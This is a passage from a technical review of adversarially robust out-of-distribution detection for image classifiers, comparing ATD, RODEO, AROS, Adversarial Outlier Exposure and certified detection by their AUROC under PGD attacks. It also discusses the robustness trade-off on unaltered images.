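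average over ID data of log D(x + δ) + α · average over real outliers of log(1 − D(x′ + δ′)) + (1 − α) · average over generated features of log(1 − D(z))

where D is the estimated probability of being ID, δ and δ′ are the worst changes that PGD finds, and α is 0.5. The real outliers are photographs of food.

The generated features get no adversarial gradient steps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that these features are already adversarial, because the generator is trained to fool the discriminator. Attacking them as well made the detector worse, possibly because they keep changing during training, so the discriminator never gets a stable target.

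Much of ATD's robustness comes from the features it starts with. Replacing them with features from a normally trained network lowered AUROC under the two-sided attack from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping the robust features but training the discriminator without attacks gave 51.1%, still higher than any earlier defence.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked ATD with input changes computed on seven other detectors, and its AUROC never fell below 86.5%. This makes it less likely that ATD only seemed robust because its own gradients were misleading, since the transferred changes might then have worked. On CIFAR-100, however, ATD's AUROC under the direct two-sided attack was only 55.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

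### RODEO: near and varied outliers

ATD and ALOE depend on a fixed set of real outliers, which may look nothing like the training data. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, a method first presented at a conference in 2024, make new outliers for each dataset:

1. Find words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw".
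2. Add noise to a training image, equivalent to 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, using gradients from a version of CLIP to make the picture match the new words.
4. Discard pictures that still match the original class name too well.

The amount of noise is random, so some outliers keep most of the original image and others can change more. A classifier then trains on the ID images and generated outliers, both perturbed with ten PGD steps, and learns to put the outliers in an extra class. At test time the attack takes 1,000 steps.

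Mirzaei and colleagues compared sources of outliers for this training procedure. In some tests, one class of a dataset was ID and the other classes were OOD, and in the rest, the outliers were defective products or diseased patients.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head scans | Six datasets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
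| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
| DreamOOD | 58.2 / 24.7 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 62.4 / 22.7 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

*AUROC in per cent without and with an attack on both sides, from Mirzaei and colleagues.*

On CIFAR-10, RODEO's pictures work only slightly better as outliers than ordinary ImageNet photographs, which already resemble the training data. Their advantage is largest on digits and head scans, where photographs make poor outliers. The method still fails on some data, such as the product photographs of MVTec AD, where AUROC is 61.5% without an attack and 14.9% with one.

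Mirzaei and colleagues also prove, for a simple model, that training on distant outliers increases the error under attack. Suppose the means of the ID data and the test outliers are 4 apart, each group has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any point by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centered 4 from the ID mean, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker succeeds on 6.7% of each group. If they are centered at 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the attacker gets 31% of the test outliers past it. But the proof compares fixed boundaries, and a user who sets the threshold on ID data could move the boundary back to 2. AUROC would be the same in both cases, so the experiments, which use AUROC, are better evidence.

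On the usual CIFAR-10 test, RODEO averages 93.2% across several outlier datasets without an attack and 69.5% under attack, about the same as ATD's 94.3% and 69.1%. Its lead under attack is clearer on CIFAR-100, where it gets 64.7% to ATD's 54.8%.

### AROS: features that return to a fixed point

These averages include easy outliers such as handwritten digits. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, report separate results for near outliers, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as outliers for each other. The attack again perturbs both inliers and outliers at 8/255, with 1,000 steps.

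| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2 / 1.6 | 87.5 / 2.0 |
| ALOE | 78.8 / 16.1 | 43.6 / 1.3 |
| ATD | 82.0 / 37.1 | 57.5 / 12.1 |
| RODEO | 75.6 / 37.8 | 61.5 / 29.0 |
| AROS | 88.2 / 80.1 | 74.3 / 67.0 |

*AUROC in per cent without and with an attack, from Mirzaei and Mathis.*

Under attack, even RODEO and ATD do worse than guessing on near outliers, but RODEO gets 85.1% on LSUN scenes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, slightly more than AROS.

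AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's own method, makes its pseudo-outliers without gradient steps. It takes features from an adversarially trained classifier and, like VOS, samples unlikely points from their distribution. It then passes real and artificial features through a neural ODE, a layer that changes a feature vector z continuously according to

dz/dt = h(z)

where h is a small network. The training loss encourages ID and OOD features to settle at stable equilibria, points to which the system returns after a small disturbance. For example, if dz/dt = −z, a disturbance of 1 shrinks to e⁻⁵, or 0.007, after the five units of time that AROS uses. A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the ID and OOD equilibria apart.

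As printed, one term of the loss rewards positive diagonal entries in the derivative of h. The stability theorem that Mirzaei and Mathis cite requires negative entries, so the sign is probably a misprint.

| Version of AROS | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| without the stability loss | 81.4 | 17.6 |
| features from a normally trained classifier | 90.1 | 56.7 |
| ordinary final layer | 85.6 | 67.3 |
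| random noise as artificial features | 85.3 | 76.5 |
| full method | 88.2 | 80.1 |

*AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 outliers, from Mirzaei and Mathis.*

The pseudo-outliers contribute least to robustness against attack. Replacing them with random noise lowers performance under attack by less than four points, while removing the stability loss lowers it by more than 60.

The stability theorem doesn't guarantee that AROS resists an attack, because it applies only to small disturbances near an equilibrium, and nothing limits how far a pixel change of 8/255 can move the features. The layer also shrinks both disturbances and gradients, which could make the attacker's search less effective. Two stronger attacks lowered AUROC only to 78.9% and 76.4%, which is reassuring, but independent tests would be more convincing.

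### How robust is Adversarial Outlier Exposure?

Botschen and colleagues tested AOE against a much weaker attack, a single FGSM step that increased the outlier-exposure loss and altered only outliers. AOE's AUROC fell more slowly than plain OE's as the step size grew, and it always stayed well above 50%. Plain OE's AUROC fell below 50% on some outlier sets, but only at step sizes above 0.75.

Plain OE's good performance shows that the attack was weak, even though its step of 0.75 is nearly 50 brightness levels if it applies to normalised inputs. In the ALOE experiments, a ten-step attack with changes of only one level cut OE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 98.5% to 25.1%. That attack also altered ID images, but an attack that altered only outliers in the ATOM experiments reduced OE's AUROC to 0.3%.

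AOE trains against almost the same kind of step that the attack uses, so catastrophic overfitting could make it look robust when it isn't. The attack also targets the wrong quantity, because it follows the outlier-exposure loss while the tested detector scores by energy.

A convincing test would follow the later evaluations:

- Run at least 100 PGD steps from several random starts on the score that the detector actually uses.
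- Limit changes to 8/255 on the original pixel scale.
- Attack ID images, outliers and both, and report the three results separately.
- Include near outliers, and check for misleading gradients with changes computed on other networks.

AOE would probably do poorly when ID images are attacked, since it alters only outliers during training. ATOM also alters only outliers, and its AUROC fell to 15.6% in that test. It is harder to predict whether AOE resists multi-step attacks on outliers.

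### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Adversarial training on ID data tends to make detectors worse at detecting unaltered outliers. Botschen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Liwei Song and others that identified this trade-off, and later comparisons mostly support it. Mirzaei and Mathis compared normally and adversarially trained classifiers using three outlier scores and four pairs of datasets. Adversarial training lowered AUROC on unaltered images in ten of the twelve comparisons. For example, with MSP and CIFAR-100 outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC fell from 87.9% to 79.3%. Adversarial training raised AUROC under attack in all twelve comparisons, but never above 28%.

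One likely reason is that adversarial training trains the network to treat everything near a training image as belonging to that image's class. This widens the region that the detector accepts, and some real outliers fall inside it. In a two-dimensional example from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, attacking the ID points during training widened the boundary around them, while attacking the outliers tightened it, so protecting one group can leave the other more vulnerable. Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate and usually less confident, which narrows the gap between ID images and outliers.

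Training on outliers can recover much of the detection performance that adversarial training loses on unaltered images. In the ALOE experiments, adversarial training on ID data alone lowered AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 87.2%, but ALOE reached 98.3%, almost as much as plain OE. Those experiments used small changes, though, and at 8/255 Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured only 84.3% for ALOE on unaltered images. AROS loses less, since adversarially trained features lower its AUROC by two points on unaltered images and raise it by 23 points under attack.

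### Certified detection

A failed attack doesn't prove that a detector is safe, because a better search might succeed. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed a certified alternative in 2020. As Botschen and colleagues describe it, the training loss penalises the largest difference between logits anywhere in a small box around each outlier. A limit on these differences also limits confidence. If no logit in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 1, no class can have a probability above

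1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹) = 23%

The difficulty is finding a limit that holds for every point in the box. Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The calculation covers every point in the box without a search, so no attack within the box can break the limit.

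Such limits can be very loose because interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. These errors accumulate over many layers, so the network has to be trained specifically to keep the limits tight. Together, PGD and certification give a range for the maximum confidence near an outlier. If PGD finds a confidence of 30% and the certified limit is 45%, the true maximum lies between the two.

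Chen and colleagues note that Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained guarantees for photographs from other classification tasks as well as for noise. But each guarantee covers only the box around one outlier, so it doesn't apply to an unfamiliar image outside that box. It also doesn't stop an attacker from making the detector reject a normal image.
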